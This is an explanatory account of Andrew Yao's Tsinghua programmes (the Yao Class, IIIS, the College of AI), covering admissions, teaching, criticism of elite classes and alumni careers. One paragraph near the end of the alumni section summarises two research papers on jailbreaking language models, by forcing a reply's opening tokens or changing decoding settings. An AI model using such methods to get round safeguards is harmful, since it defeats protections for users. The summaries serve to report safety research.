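# Andrew Yao's institutions in China: the Yao Class, IIIS, the Tsinghua College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

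## Yao's return to China and the design of the Yao Class

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao is a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which, with neighbouring Peking University, is one of China's top two universities. He holds doctorates in physics from Harvard and in computer science from the University of Illinois, and he taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to China in 2004. His work deals with the limits of efficient computation. In part of it, he explains when numbers that a program generates from a short random seed can pass for truly random ones, a question on which much of cryptography depends. He also founded the field of communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute an answer when each holds only part of the input. In 2000 he became the first person of Chinese descent to receive the Association for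 Computing Machinery's Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Yao's move to Beijing began with a meeting in Shanghai in 2002. He met Chinese computer scientists there, and some Tsinghua graduate students came to his lectures, according to Tsinghua University's profile *Professor Andrew Chi Chih Yao* (2007). A year later he agreed to help the university recruit ten visiting professors, Chinese scholars of algorithms and complexity with posts abroad, who each spent a month or two a year at Tsinghua. In 2004 he left Princeton and joined Tsinghua himself. Two explanations for the move come from Tsinghua, his employer. Yao said that the university and the government both wanted world-class Chinese universities and that he could contribute to the effort, while Wilson Khor, writing some fifteen years after the move, attributed it to affection for China.

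He went on to found or lead a series of bodies. The dates up to 2021 follow the chronology that Tsinghua University publishes for one of them, IIIS:

- 2005: the Yao Class, an experimental undergraduate class in computer science
- 2007: the Institute for Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS)
- 2011: the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which grew from ITCS and houses the Yao Class
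- 2019: the Zhi Class, for undergraduates in artificial intelligence
- 2020: the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute outside the university
- 2021: an undergraduate class in quantum information
- 2024: Tsinghua's College of AI, with Yao as dean

### The pilot class

Yao put undergraduates near the start of this list because he thought they were China's great advantage. In a *People's Daily* interview excerpted in Tsinghua's admissions guide, *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* (2019), he said that he had taught undergraduates at the most famous American universities and that no other country had students as good as China's. He argued that bringing the most gifted students together, teaching them well and letting them compete in a healthy way would produce a "genius class". The official aim in the guide is to train computer scientists who can compete with or outdo undergraduates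 from MIT and Princeton. In 2007 Yao had said that he wanted world-level talents, not "mere programmers".

Yao set up the class after discussions with Shen Xiangyang, then head of the Microsoft Research Asia laboratory in Beijing, and it was first called the Microsoft Special Pilot CS Class. Researchers from the laboratory shared the teaching with Yao and other Tsinghua professors. Tsinghua University's *Prof. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao sent words to the special pilot CS class* (2008) describes a class meeting at which the university appointed three of the laboratory's staff as adjunct teachers. At the same meeting, the university's vice president, Xu Chen, presented the class as a successor to Tsinghua's earlier pilot classes in mathematics and physics and in the humanities and social sciences.

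The pilot class had eight core courses, all in English. Yao made his students write up their exercises in LaTeX, the typesetting software mathematicians and computer scientists use for papers. He planned for them to spend the whole fourth year on research and practical training at companies such as Microsoft.

Tsinghua's publications give different founding dates for the Yao Class. The IIIS chronology dates the founding to 2005 and the first enrolment to 2006, while the 2007 profile and the 2008 account give 2006 as the founding year. Lou Tiancheng, who entered Tsinghua in 2004, recalled in the 2019 guide that he joined the first class after more than a year in the computer science department. The first Yao Class graduates left in 2008, four years after Lou's arrival. Most likely, Yao founded the class in 2005 with students who were already at Tsinghua, and it first took new entrants directly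 in 2006. This fits the attendance at the 2008 meeting, where four year groups were present, including the class of 2005 (Tsinghua labels students by the year they enter the university).

### Getting in

Chinese universities admit most of their students on the gaokao, the national entrance examination. The Yao Class draws heavily on olympiad admission, which gives students a university place for results in national or international science competitions, without the usual reliance on the gaokao. *拔尖计划15年,清华"姚班"的天才们去了哪儿?* (2024), an article about elite university classes that Wenxuecity reposted without naming the original outlet, gives the best account from the students' side. Xu Nan, one of the students in it, heard while still at school that almost everyone on the admissions list came from the national training squads for the mathematics and physics olympiads, along with a few top gaokao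 scorers from individual provinces. He later learned that only a few of the 90-odd students in his own year had entered by another route.

The other route is selection by application and examination. In 2019, candidates had to be registered for the gaokao with science subjects, make Tsinghua their first choice and expect a score high enough for admission. Applications opened on 30 June and closed on 2 July. A panel of experts reviewed them, and the university announced the shortlist on 5 July. Shortlisted candidates came to the campus between 7 and 9 July for written tests and interviews. Those who passed could join the class only if they also gained admission to Tsinghua on the ordinary terms. The university expected to take 25 students for the Yao Class and 25 for the Zhi Class in this way.

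The university also tests students who have just arrived. In 2021, this second round took place from 3 to 5 September, according to *交叉信息院2021年报*, the annual report of Tsinghua University's IIIS. When Xu Nan took the test, it was a two-and-a-half-hour joint paper in mathematics and physics. He thought the call telling him he had passed was a scam. Tsinghua University's selection rules for 2023, *2023年清华大学计算机科学实验班（姚班）选拔方案*, keep the order of application, review and test but no longer set a fixed number of places.

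Yao describes the selection differently. He told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that more than 100 people apply each year and that "we" pick 12 or 13, based on a "spark of innovation" and not on scores. Those figures cannot refer to recent intakes, because the Yao Class alone took 38 students in 2021, and the three classes Yao then ran took 86 in total. He may have meant the earliest years or one of the admission routes. Interviews do leave room to judge originality, but most students enter with an olympiad medal or a provincial first place, both of which are examination results.

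### The four years

Yao's principle for the class is to teach fewer, harder courses. Wu Yi, who entered in 2010, wrote in the 2019 guide that Yao had dropped the courses he found dull or pointless and cut the credit requirement, so that the remaining courses went deeper and students had time to think. Chen Danqi, who entered in 2008, compared the theory courses with graduate courses abroad and recalled that much of the work was in the homework. The guide is a recruitment brochure, so its former students will be kind to the programme, but the people in the Wenxuecity article agree that the courses are demanding. A doctoral student who had been a teaching assistant there thought the specialist undergraduate courses went further than the graduate ones. Xu Nan rarely skipped a lecture because missing one left him unable to follow the next.

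By 2019 the eight core courses had grown into a list of 25, all still taught in English. Students spend the first two years on the foundations of computer science and specialise in the last two. In 2019 they could choose theory, security, systems, computational economics, computational biology, machine intelligence, network science or quantum information. Each student has a tutor from entry to graduation. In the third year all students spend one term at a university abroad and attend a winter camp together in Hong Kong, Australia or Singapore. Research projects and a thesis fill much of the third and fourth years. In 2019 the university sent some of the best fourth-year students to do research at places such as Harvard, MIT, Google and Baidu.

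Liu Hao, another student in the Wenxuecity article, wanted to be an astrophysicist. At school he trained for the physics olympiad for at least four hours a day, and in his last year he won a gold medal, which guaranteed him a place at Tsinghua. The astronomy department did not take undergraduates then, but a teacher there told him that astronomers need computing as much as physics, so he signed up for the Yao Class with almost no idea of what computer science was.

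At first Liu could not always follow his classmates' conversation. He found his way by writing to professors and joining a research group. His introductory cryptography teacher encouraged the class to use machine learning on a cryptographic problem. Liu began the problem as coursework, but it came to take priority over his other classes, and after more than a year he had solved part of it. By the fourth year he and his friends talked mostly about how to get into good doctoral programmes abroad. He got an offer, stayed on campus, and used his free time for a project in the astronomy department, where he is training a neural network to find gravitational microlensing, the brief brightening of a distant star when another object passes in front of it.

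Liu's research grew out of a course and a professor's willingness to take on a beginner, not the fourth-year placement at a famous laboratory. Many of his classmates also publish early. Tsinghua University's *2024 年清华学堂计算机科学实验班（姚班）报考指南* (2024) credits Yao Class students with 485 papers written as undergraduates up to December 2023, including 376 with the student as a main or corresponding author. The guide also counts 587 graduates, so the average is below one paper each, which is still a lot for undergraduates.

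The programme's outline has changed little since 2019, but the university now promises all students some opportunities that were once for a selected group. According to Tsinghua University's *清华大学 2022 年“姚班”“智班”“量信班”报考指南* (2022), all fourth-year students, not just a selected group, spend the full year doing research at universities and companies, including Tsinghua and Microsoft Research Asia. In 2019, the "pre-research programme", which included one-to-one supervision and work on the institute's own projects, was for students of special promise. According to Tsinghua University's current description, *Yao Class*, the institute offers such a programme to every student. The Yao Class still includes a fully funded term abroad, and Yao, born in 1946, is still listed as the chair professor.

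### Three classes, then three tracks

The Zhi Class opened in 2019. Its name is the Chinese character for "intelligence", which is also the last character of Yao's Chinese name, Yao Qizhi. Yao justified the class by saying that artificial intelligence touches philosophy, neuroscience, psychology and sociology, and that treating it merely as part of computer science undervalued it. In the lower years, students took mathematics, computing and core AI courses, including machine learning, deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing. Yao taught the applied mathematics course. Students later joined "AI+X" projects, which combined AI with another discipline, and did internships in industry. Like the Yao Class, the Zhi Class drew its teachers from IIIS, and students could switch between the two in the second half of their second year.

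On 24 May 2021 Tsinghua opened the quantum information class, its first undergraduate programme in that field, again with Yao as chief professor. Yao said at the ceremony that quantum technology had reached a new stage, and that both national strategy and industry needed people trained for it in advance. Students of quantum computing need to learn many-particle physics, laboratory practice, complexity theory and cryptography, and neither a physics nor a computing degree normally covers all of these. Tsinghua admitted 19 students to the new class in its first year, compared with 29 to the Zhi Class and 38 to the Yao Class.

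According to Tsinghua University, it merged the three classes in August 2022 into a single Yao Class with tracks in computer science and technology, artificial intelligence, and quantum information. It said the merger would give students a broader grounding and a better choice of specialisation. Graduates of every track now receive the same engineering degree, in computer science and technology. Before the merger, "Yao Class" meant only the computer science class, so a larger Yao Class after 2022 does not necessarily mean that Tsinghua admits more students.

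### The argument over elite classes

The Yao Class is the best known of China's many classes for top students. In 2009 the Ministry of Education started a national plan for top students in basic science, in response to the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who had asked why Chinese universities never seemed to produce outstanding talents. Tsinghua began its own Xuetang programme the same year and made the Yao Class one of its first members. Critics have argued about these schemes ever since, and three of their complaints apply to the Yao Class.

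Liu Hao said people pick the Yao Class because it is the hardest to get into. He explained that many applicants choose the course with the highest entry mark because otherwise they feel they have wasted a good score, and that most do not really know what they want to study. This is a problem for a programme that looks for a strong interest in computing. Wang Xinfeng, an education researcher at Beijing Normal University, found the same problem in other elite programmes, where some students had not understood the training before they joined and later found that it did not suit them. Many told her team that they wanted clearer information in advance.

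The class also puts students under pressure. A classmate who had come first in his province in the gaokao told Liu that he had nearly collapsed in his first year. After twelve years of believing that effort brings reward, he was revising three hours for each hour of lectures and still getting lower marks than people who opened their books a week before the exam. Xu Nan, who did not yet know what research was, watched a fellow first-year publish at a leading conference as first author. Psychologists call this the big-fish-little-pond effect. Students judge their ability against the people around them, so the same student feels weaker in a stronger group. Yao counts on competition among gifted students to make the class what it is, but for some of them that competition is a source of distress. A handful of interviews cannot show how common such distress is, and the top scorer's story is second-hand.

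Liu Yunshan, an education scholar at Peking University, goes further in *拔尖与创新* (2018) and doubts that elite selection and originality are compatible. Liu argues that a programme for top students aims "not to fail", while innovation requires people who are not afraid to fail. According to Liu, strong competition makes young people close themselves off and tempts them into work that only looks new. The study is about elite programmes in general, and Liu Hao's year on a cryptographic problem that he only partly solved suggests that its argument does not describe the whole Yao Class.

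The main reply to both complaints is that students can leave. Wang defends rules that let students who do not fit return to an ordinary class and let others join from outside, arguing that this protects the quality of the training and respects the individual. These rules help students who have chosen badly, but do less for those who like the subject and merely feel stupid, unless leaving carries no shame.

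The last complaint is about fairness. Zhang (2015) observed that universities in the national plan put their best students and teaching resources into it. By early 2014 the plan covered 4,500 students at 20 universities. Yao Class graduates acknowledge the advantage. Wu Yi wrote that members could choose a professor and start research in their early years, and that students in other departments might not have that chance. In 2021 IIIS had 39 academic staff for 86 new undergraduates and 62 new graduate students, a ratio few departments can match.

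Tsinghua's answer is the idea behind the Xuetang programme, that the strongest students are front-runners who pull the others along. This is a reasonable hope, but an advantage for a few students does not show that the others gained. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *我国拔尖创新人才的选拔与培养*, defend elite education on other grounds. They studied five programmes, not including the Yao Class, and praised their varied selection, step-by-step training and support for students. Wang's team reports that, in 1,919 questionnaires, students in the current version of the national plan rated themselves above others on creative confidence, critical thinking and motivation. The universities had already picked these students for their ability, so the self-ratings cannot separate what the classes add from what the students brought with them. Wang herself thinks it is too early to judge the plan.

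## Where Yao Class graduates went, and what that shows

By the autumn of 2026 about 840 people had graduated from the Yao Class, though published totals differ. In July 2026 two articles, 虎嗅网's *实习生日薪5500元，清华姚班凭什么成为AI 圈的“硬通货”* (2026) and 愛傳媒's *從OpenAI、DeepSeek到AI 北京清華「姚班」專出頂尖人才* (2026), gave about 750. In November, Phoenix Weekly's *海淀最值钱的“土特产”* (2026) gave nearly 840 and 最人物's *日薪5500元，中国最贵年轻人，挤入一个班* (2026) gave more than 840. The last total in Tsinghua's admissions guides is 587, for the 16 cohorts up to 2023.

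These figures are compatible. The 2021 intake was 86 students across Yao's three classes. Three cohorts of that size would raise the total from 587 to roughly 840 by the summer of 2026. Two would raise it to about 750, so the July articles probably repeated a count from 2025. This calculation assumes that the newer totals include graduates of the AI and quantum classes, which is likely after the 2022 merger.

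The Tsinghua IIIS website differs from the other sources, giving "360+" as the number of undergraduates the institute has trained. The 2019 Tsinghua University guide lists more than 300 alumni, so 360 was probably right a year or two later. The web page also describes the three tracks that date from 2022, so it looks as if someone updated the text but not the number.

Tsinghua says "the vast majority" of graduates go on to further study but gives no percentage. The number who teach at universities has grown quickly. Tsinghua University's 2024 guide lists 36, nearly 20 of them in China, including Hong Kong. *IIIS Alumni*, an undated Tsinghua IIIS page, lists nearly 60. Phoenix Weekly cites figures the institute released in September 2026, which put the total at nearly 65, with nearly 35 in China. The latest total is about one graduate in 13, but the share is higher among those old enough to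 have finished a doctorate. Sixty-five professors would be about one in five of the roughly 300 people who had graduated by 2019.

Five alumni have won Sloan fellowships, which go to promising young scientists at North American universities. The 2024 guide lists four of them: Ge Rong (2019), Ma Tengyu (2021), Chen Danqi (2022) and Li Yuanzhi (2023).

### Founders

Yin Qi, the best-known founder from the class, entered Tsinghua's automation department in 2006 through the university's own entrance test and the gaokao, not as an olympiad student. Later in his first year he was chosen from 150 candidates to join a Yao Class of 59. According to 最人物, he got his placement at Microsoft Research Asia in his second year, two years ahead of the programme's schedule, and worked on face recognition that Microsoft used in Xbox and Bing.

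Tang Wenbin, a programming competitor from the same class, came to the laboratory as an intern in 2010. That June, Apple released its first phone with a front camera, and he and Yin wrote a game for it in which players move their heads to swing a scarecrow and drive off crows. Yang Mu, a year below Yin, joined the project. The game reached the top three free apps in China and earned a few thousand yuan. In 2011 the three founded Megvii.

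They tried more consumer games, which made no money, and then sold face recognition to other companies through a platform called Face++. In 2014 their software won three international evaluations, ahead of Facebook's team. A year later Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, showed an audience in Germany how to pay with one's face, and Megvii became famous. By 2019 it was valued at $4 billion and had products in more than 100 Chinese cities. It was still losing money when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, because its engineers had to tune the software for each new setting.

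In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put 28 Chinese organisations, including Megvii, on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a licence. Most were police bodies in Xinjiang. The department said the 28 were implicated in the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Megvii replied that there were no grounds for including it and that it obeyed the law wherever it operated. It said Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. Those figures don't show how customers there used its products. 最人物's account of the company mentions the American restrictions only as a threat to Megvii's supply of chips, one of several pressures that led Yin to abandon the stock market listing.

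Yin now heads StepFun, which builds large AI models. StepFun has invested in a robotics company that Tang founded with Fan Haoqiang, who entered the Yao Class in 2013.

Lou Tiancheng, one of the first Yao Class students, stayed at Tsinghua for a doctorate under Yao. He worked on self-driving cars at Google and then at Baidu, but left Baidu after eight months, partly because he was impatient with its approval procedures. At the end of 2016 he founded Pony.ai with Peng Jun, Baidu's chief architect. Most start-ups planned to begin with driver assistance and work up to full autonomy, but Lou aimed for driverless cars from the start because he believed a large enough fleet would eventually record every situation that can occur on the road.

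Pony.ai opened a small trial service in Guangzhou in 2018, and Lou then found that he had been wrong. Falling objects, strange roadworks and pedestrians in the wrong place kept creating new cases, however many the company solved. It lost between $70 million and $100 million in 2019, and some of its peers retreated to driver assistance. Pony.ai survived and listed its shares in the United States in 2024.

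### Academics

Ge Rong, who was in the first class with Lou, did his doctorate at Princeton. In his fourth year he decided that deep learning was about to take off, so he switched from the subject he had worked on for years to the theory of machine learning. He later became a professor at Duke University. Ma Tengyu, who entered the class in 2008, also went to Princeton and now teaches at Stanford. He founded Voyage AI, a company that makes embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning.

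Chen Danqi entered the same year as Ma. She earned her doctorate at Stanford and became a professor at Princeton, where she studies how computers read and answer questions about text. She has since joined Thinking Machines, an American AI company, according to 虎嗅网. A count of professors therefore includes some people who also work for companies.

### Researchers at AI laboratories

Two AI researchers share the English spelling Yao Shunyu. The Yao Class graduate is 姚顺雨, who entered in 2015, earned his doctorate at Princeton and worked at OpenAI on Operator and Deep Research, two systems that carry out tasks on the web. He joined Tencent in late 2025 as chief AI scientist, in charge of its Hunyuan models. The other, 姚顺宇, studied physics at Tsinghua and later worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An English-language article that gives only the name and "Tsinghua" could be about either man,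 so the employer is the safest way to tell them apart.

The Yao Class graduate is best known for ReAct, a method he developed as a doctoral student with colleagues at Princeton and Google. Yao, Zhao and colleagues presented it in *ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* (2022). At the time, researchers had two separate ways to improve a language model's performance. They could have it write out its reasoning before answering, but it could then use only what it had learned in training and often made up facts. Or they could have it issue commands, such as to a website, but it then had nowhere to work out a plan.

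ReAct combines the two in a loop. It requires no further training, because the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model continues in the same pattern. The model first writes a thought about what information is needed, then an action in a fixed format, such as a search for a Wikipedia article. An ordinary program carries out the search and adds the result to the text. The model continues from the longer text with its next thought, and the loop repeats until it issues the command to finish with an answer.

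One question in the paper is which other device can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally designed for. The model searches for the Apple Remote and finds that the program was called Front Row. Its search for Front Row finds no exact match, but its written thoughts let it recover by picking "Front Row (software)" from a list of similar titles. That page lists the keyboard's function keys as another way to control the program, and the model gives that answer.

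Shunyu Yao and his co-authors tested ReAct on PaLM, a Google model that was then among the largest. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% without written thoughts. An earlier system trained on expert demonstrations completed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that Shunyu Yao had helped build, PaLM bought the right product 40% of the time with ReAct and 30% without the thoughts.

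On factual questions that require information from several articles, ReAct alone scored 27%, slightly below the 29% for plain written reasoning. Combining the two gave the best result, 35%. In a sample of failures checked by hand, invented facts caused 56% of the failures in plain reasoning and none of those in ReAct, which more often got stuck or reasoned badly about what it had found. The scores are now only of historical interest, but most AI agents still work in some version of this loop.

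Chen Lijie, two years ahead of Yao Shunyu, went from Tsinghua to MIT for a doctorate in computational complexity, the field in which Andrew Yao made his name. He became an assistant professor at Berkeley, then took leave and joined OpenAI around the start of 2026 to work on mathematical reasoning. Wu Zuofan and Ren Zhizhou, who entered the class shortly after Yao Shunyu, work at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were on the team for R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in 2025.

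Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, entered Tsinghua's ordinary computer science department in 2011, but both 虎嗅网 and 愛傳媒 wrongly list him as a Yao Class graduate. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is among the most successful Chinese model companies, so including him makes the class look considerably more important.

Few graduates are known for work on AI safety. None of the alumni in Tsinghua's guides specialises in it, and the press profiles are about products, companies and pay. The clearest exception is Lyu Kaifeng, who co-wrote *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) with Qi, Panda and others. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's reply, so an attacker who can force a different opening can often get a harmful answer. Chen Danqi co-wrote *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*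 (2023), which showed that changing only the settings for how a model picks its next word could defeat the safeguards of 11 open models, but most of her work has been on language understanding.

### Leaving and returning

Critics in China used to sum up the Yao Class as "graduate, then go abroad", with some justification. According to 虎嗅网, only about 44.6% of alumni had stayed in China to study or work as of 2024. By contrast, Global Times' *Over 60% of Tsinghua graduates who studied abroad have returned China* (2025) reports that 18.4% of students across Tsinghua who finished a first degree in 2024 went abroad for further study. 虎嗅网 attributes the early departures to China's lack of good research posts, computing power and an academic community at the time.

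Tsinghua as a whole faces the same complaint. Yicai's *Tsinghua Confirms Most Chinese Alumni Want to Work in China* describes how the university answered a rumour that about 80% of its graduates move abroad. Tsinghua reported that 91.7% of verified alumni live in China, and that over 60% of those who graduated between 2002 and 2011 and studied abroad have come back. These figures come from a WeChat service run by the alumni association. People who live in China are more likely to use WeChat and register with the service, so the true shares are probably lower.

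More than half of Yao Class graduates now work in China, according to Phoenix Weekly, which cites the institute's September 2026 figures. This suggests that the share has risen since 2024, but not necessarily because many graduates have returned. Recent cohorts are large, so the share would also rise if more of their members stayed in China. The 2024 and 2026 figures may also define "in China" differently.

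Some graduates are known to have returned to China. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, and Hu Yuanming, who entered the class in 2013, came back from MIT to start a graphics software company. Chen Lijie joined OpenAI at about the time Yao Shunyu left.

Chinese companies can now offer more money and computing power than they once could, but the most famous evidence for this is false. In July 2026 a screenshot spread online that appeared to show DeepSeek offering a Yao Class intern 5,500 yuan a day, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) treated the offer as real but exceptional. Phoenix Weekly later reported that this and the story that Tencent pays Yao Shunyu more than 100 million yuan a year were both debunked rumours.

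### How much credit belongs to the class

For a group of 840 people, Yao Class graduates hold a remarkable number of senior posts, but it is much harder to say how many would hold them without the Yao Class. The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions* says the class has had a profound impact on China's technology pioneers. A popular slogan in 2026 went further, claiming that the class "holds up half of global AI", but as 愛傳媒 noted, this is rhetoric and not a statistic.

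Tsinghua picks Yao Class students because they are already exceptional. About 90 entered in 2026, according to an unofficial count in QbitAI's *去年归国的徐梦迪，成了清华姚班班主任* (2026). Some 66 had secured places early through competitions and similar routes, and 24 came through the tests for new students. About 27 were top competitors in informatics. Chen Lijie had come first at the International Olympiad in Informatics before his first Yao Class lecture. Students like him would probably have done well in any good department.

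Graduates' careers alone cannot show how much the class's teaching added and how much is due to selection. No one has compared the graduates with similar students who did not join, most obviously those who narrowly failed the second round of tests and stayed in other Tsinghua departments.

Comparing the Yao Class with the rest of Tsinghua gives a rough check on its importance. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who works on data mining and machine learning, taught Yang Zhilin as an undergraduate. In 2019 Tang's laboratory spun off the company that became Zhipu. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Zhipu set out to build a model as good. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (2026), credits a university laboratory with nurturing the scientists who are now chasing OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's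 *中国AI为什么追得这么快* (2026), the Journal also traces China's talent network back to the founding of the Yao Class. Yet none of the three people it presents as leaders of the catch-up, Tang, Yang and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, is a Yao Class graduate. *The Thirty-Something Coup* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), which introduces a translated profile of a younger generation of leaders, names Yang, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi and Yao Shunyu, of whom only Yao Shunyu came from the class.

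So the Yao Class produced several of China's AI leaders, but not the group as a whole. Tang's laboratory gave talented Tsinghua students another way to become leaders in AI. Because his students had also won places at Tsinghua, their success does not prove that the Yao Class teaching had no effect.

The Yao Class deserves only part of the credit for its graduates' achievements. Yin and Tang Wenbin learned face recognition at Microsoft Research Asia under Sun Jian, who later became Megvii's chief scientist. He Kaiming, one of the most influential researchers in computer vision, also interned there as an undergraduate but was not in the Yao Class. Yao Shunyu developed ReAct three years after leaving Tsinghua, with other supervisors and a Google model.

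Some evidence still suggests that the teaching helped. By the end of 2023, Yao Class undergraduates had given 152 talks at leading international conferences. Olympiad training does not teach students to write research papers, so their courses and supervisors probably contributed. Phoenix Weekly argues more broadly that many graduates spent years on unfashionable basic research, such as complexity theory, which became valuable once AI companies wanted models that could reason. This fits Chen Lijie's career well, but the article starts with people who succeeded and does not follow classmates whose basic research never came into fashion.

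The class's clearest effect may be on what students chose to do. Chen Danqi said in the 2019 guide that it gave her a strong interest in computer science and made her want to continue in it. Four of the ten academics among the notable alumni in the 2024 guide took their doctorates at Princeton, where Yao taught until he moved to Beijing. Princeton is strong in theoretical computer science and would have attracted some of them anyway, but a teacher with Yao's contacts could tell students where to apply and write recommendation letters that professors there would trust.

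Classmates matter too, and their friendships are better evidence for Yao's "genius class" idea than any list of famous graduates. Zhou Dong, who entered in 2008, said he learned a great deal from the people around him and that their competitiveness made him work. Megvii's three founders met through the class and its circle, and more than a decade later Yin's company was investing in Tang's.

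## IIIS and the College of AI as research and teaching institutions

Yao founded the Yao Class before building research institutes around it. Tsinghua University dates the Institute for Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) to 2007 and IIIS to 2011, but other accounts give 2005 and 2010. The 2005 date probably confuses ITCS with the Yao Class, which later became part of it. The 2010 date may refer to the preparations for IIIS. According to Tsinghua IIIS, the institute's Center for Quantum Information already existed on 6 January 2011 and had its opening ceremony nine days later.

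### From theory to physics

ITCS had a few permanent members and many visitors, and in 2010 Tsinghua University compared this arrangement to that of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. More than twenty well-known theorists from elsewhere held chairs at ITCS, came regularly and helped supervise doctoral students. ITCS also ran China Theory Week, an annual meeting for doctoral students from around the world, and in 2010 it started a conference for papers that introduced a new concept or opened a new line of research. Its members worked on theory, security and cryptography, networks, computational biology and neuroscience, and machine learning.

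At a symposium in October 2009, Yao proposed expanding ITCS into a medium-sized institute covering all of computer science, able to compete with the world's top ten departments. Under his plan, it would have ten research areas, sixty faculty members and up to 240 doctoral students by 2020.

When Tsinghua opened IIIS two years later, the biggest addition to the five areas of ITCS was experimental physics. The Center for Quantum Information built laboratories for several competing ways of making a quantum computer, including trapped ions, superconducting circuits and defects in diamond. Eight of the 20 graduate students who joined in 2016 were physicists, according to the institute's annual report, *交叉信息院年报2016* (2017). An undated IIIS staff list shows nine faculty members and eight researchers at the center.

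This kind of research is slow. Lu Yao joined Kim Kihwan's ion group as a doctoral student in 2014 and spent about two years designing a system and buying the equipment for it. By the end of 2017 the system could control five ions separately, and tuning it took another six months. In 2019 the group reported in *Nature* a single operation that entangles four ions, linking their quantum states. Quantum computers usually entangle two at a time, so an operation on several at once could shorten their calculations.

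The institute's work in economics grew out of its computing research. In mechanism design, economists choose the rules of an auction so that self-interested bidders still produce a good outcome. In 2019, IIIS researchers proposed using neural networks to find such rules and applied a related method to online advertising auctions. The institute had opened a financial technology centre in 2016. It then set up a joint laboratory that October with the payments company Ant Financial for five years of work on blockchains, financial security and automated investment advice.

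IIIS mostly hired young researchers from abroad. Xu Wei spent twelve years in the United States, at the University of Pennsylvania, Berkeley and Google, before he joined as an assistant professor. Duan Luming, a leading quantum physicist, held a part-time chair from 2011 and left the University of Michigan in 2018 to join full-time. IIIS now has 32 senior recruits from overseas. The Yao Class has also become a source of recruits. Two of the four assistant professors who joined in 2019, Gao Yihan and Zhou Dong, were graduates of the class, and the institute had already arranged for Wu Yi to follow from OpenAI in 2020.

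### The 2020 plan and the outcome

IIIS grew steadily but missed its targets for size. In 2016 it had 22 full-time academics, 16 on the professorial track and six in research posts. In 2021, a year after the deadline, it had 39 academic staff, about two-thirds of the planned 60.

It also fell short on doctoral students. IIIS took in 14 in 2016 and 31 in 2019, although Tsinghua University also gives 33 for 2019, perhaps counting two who did not register. If the intake rose steadily and a doctorate takes five years, IIIS had around 130 doctoral students in 2020, a little over half of the planned maximum. It may have come close to that maximum since then. Its current website lists more than 610 full-time students. Judging by recent intakes, about 350 of them would be undergraduates, leaving about 260 graduate students, including master's students.

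The target of ten research areas is easier to reach, because it depends on how one divides the work. The 2019 annual report includes results in more than ten fields, from network science to energy economics. IIIS therefore reached the breadth Yao had planned before it reached the size he had planned. It did so with expensive physics laboratories that a computer science department would not normally have.

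### The growing share of AI

In 2010, machine learning and AI came last in the list of ITCS's research areas. Six years later, AI was still a small part of the institute's publicity. Of the seven research news items in the 2016 report, five are about quantum physics and two are about papers by Yao Class undergraduates, one on algorithms for large datasets and one on game theory. "Big data and AI" was one of six themes at the symposium for IIIS's fifth anniversary that December.

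The order had changed by 2019, when the report listed AI results first, including many papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. That year IIIS also opened the Zhi Class, held an international conference on distributed AI, and prepared an AI textbook for secondary schools. At its summer camp for recruiting graduate students, 11 professors spoke about computing and six about physics.

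Part of this rise comes from a change in how the institute classified its research. Computational biology was a separate area in 2010, but in 2019 the institute listed it under AI, including work on the three-dimensional structure of the genome. AI had become the larger field by number of papers and people, but the institute still gave the most prominence to its physics results, devoting most of the report's summary of the year's 205 papers to quantum experiments. Its website now lists two research centres, one for AI and one for quantum information.

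### The College of AI

Tsinghua established a separate college for AI in April 2024. Tsinghua College of AI's *Tsinghua University Establishes the College of AI* (2024) lists two aims: to advance the basic theory and architecture of AI, and to combine AI with other disciplines. The first, "AI core", includes algorithms, robots that learn by acting in the physical world, and computers that use light or quantum effects. The second, "AI+", includes medicine, vehicles, manufacturing and energy.

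Whether safety counts as a core subject or an application of AI is not settled. The Tsinghua College of AI lists safety and governance under "AI+", alongside medicine and cars, but it also names AI safety theory as a priority for future research. In a speech to visiting undergraduates, Yao (2025) mentioned safety and governance together with the core subjects.

In the same speech Yao said that the goal was a college on a par with MIT and Stanford within five years. The college had started from nothing, so he first appointed AI researchers from elsewhere in Tsinghua as adjunct professors. He planned to hire 50 full-time professors in five years and had hired ten by May 2025, which was on schedule for the first year. Those ten were assistant professors at the start of their careers, and most of the planned faculty had not yet been hired, so it was too early to tell whether the college would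 reach its goal.

Yao's main argument was about doctoral students. He believes that China already has the best undergraduate education in the world and that graduate education is the "last mile". If China wants to keep its best researchers, he argued, it has to train them through the doctorate, because after that they are independent and a university can only offer them a good place to work. Yao has a stake in the claim about undergraduates, since he designed the country's most famous undergraduate class, but his worry about the next stage is well founded. Of the 34 students who graduated from the Yao Class in 2016, 26 went abroad for further study and four continued their studies in China.

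The college advertises only graduate programmes. New students rotate between research groups before choosing a subject. Tsinghua University's *094 College of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four doctoral programmes for international applicants for 2026: electronic science, information and communication engineering, control science, and computer science. None has AI in its name, so these students will receive degrees in older disciplines.

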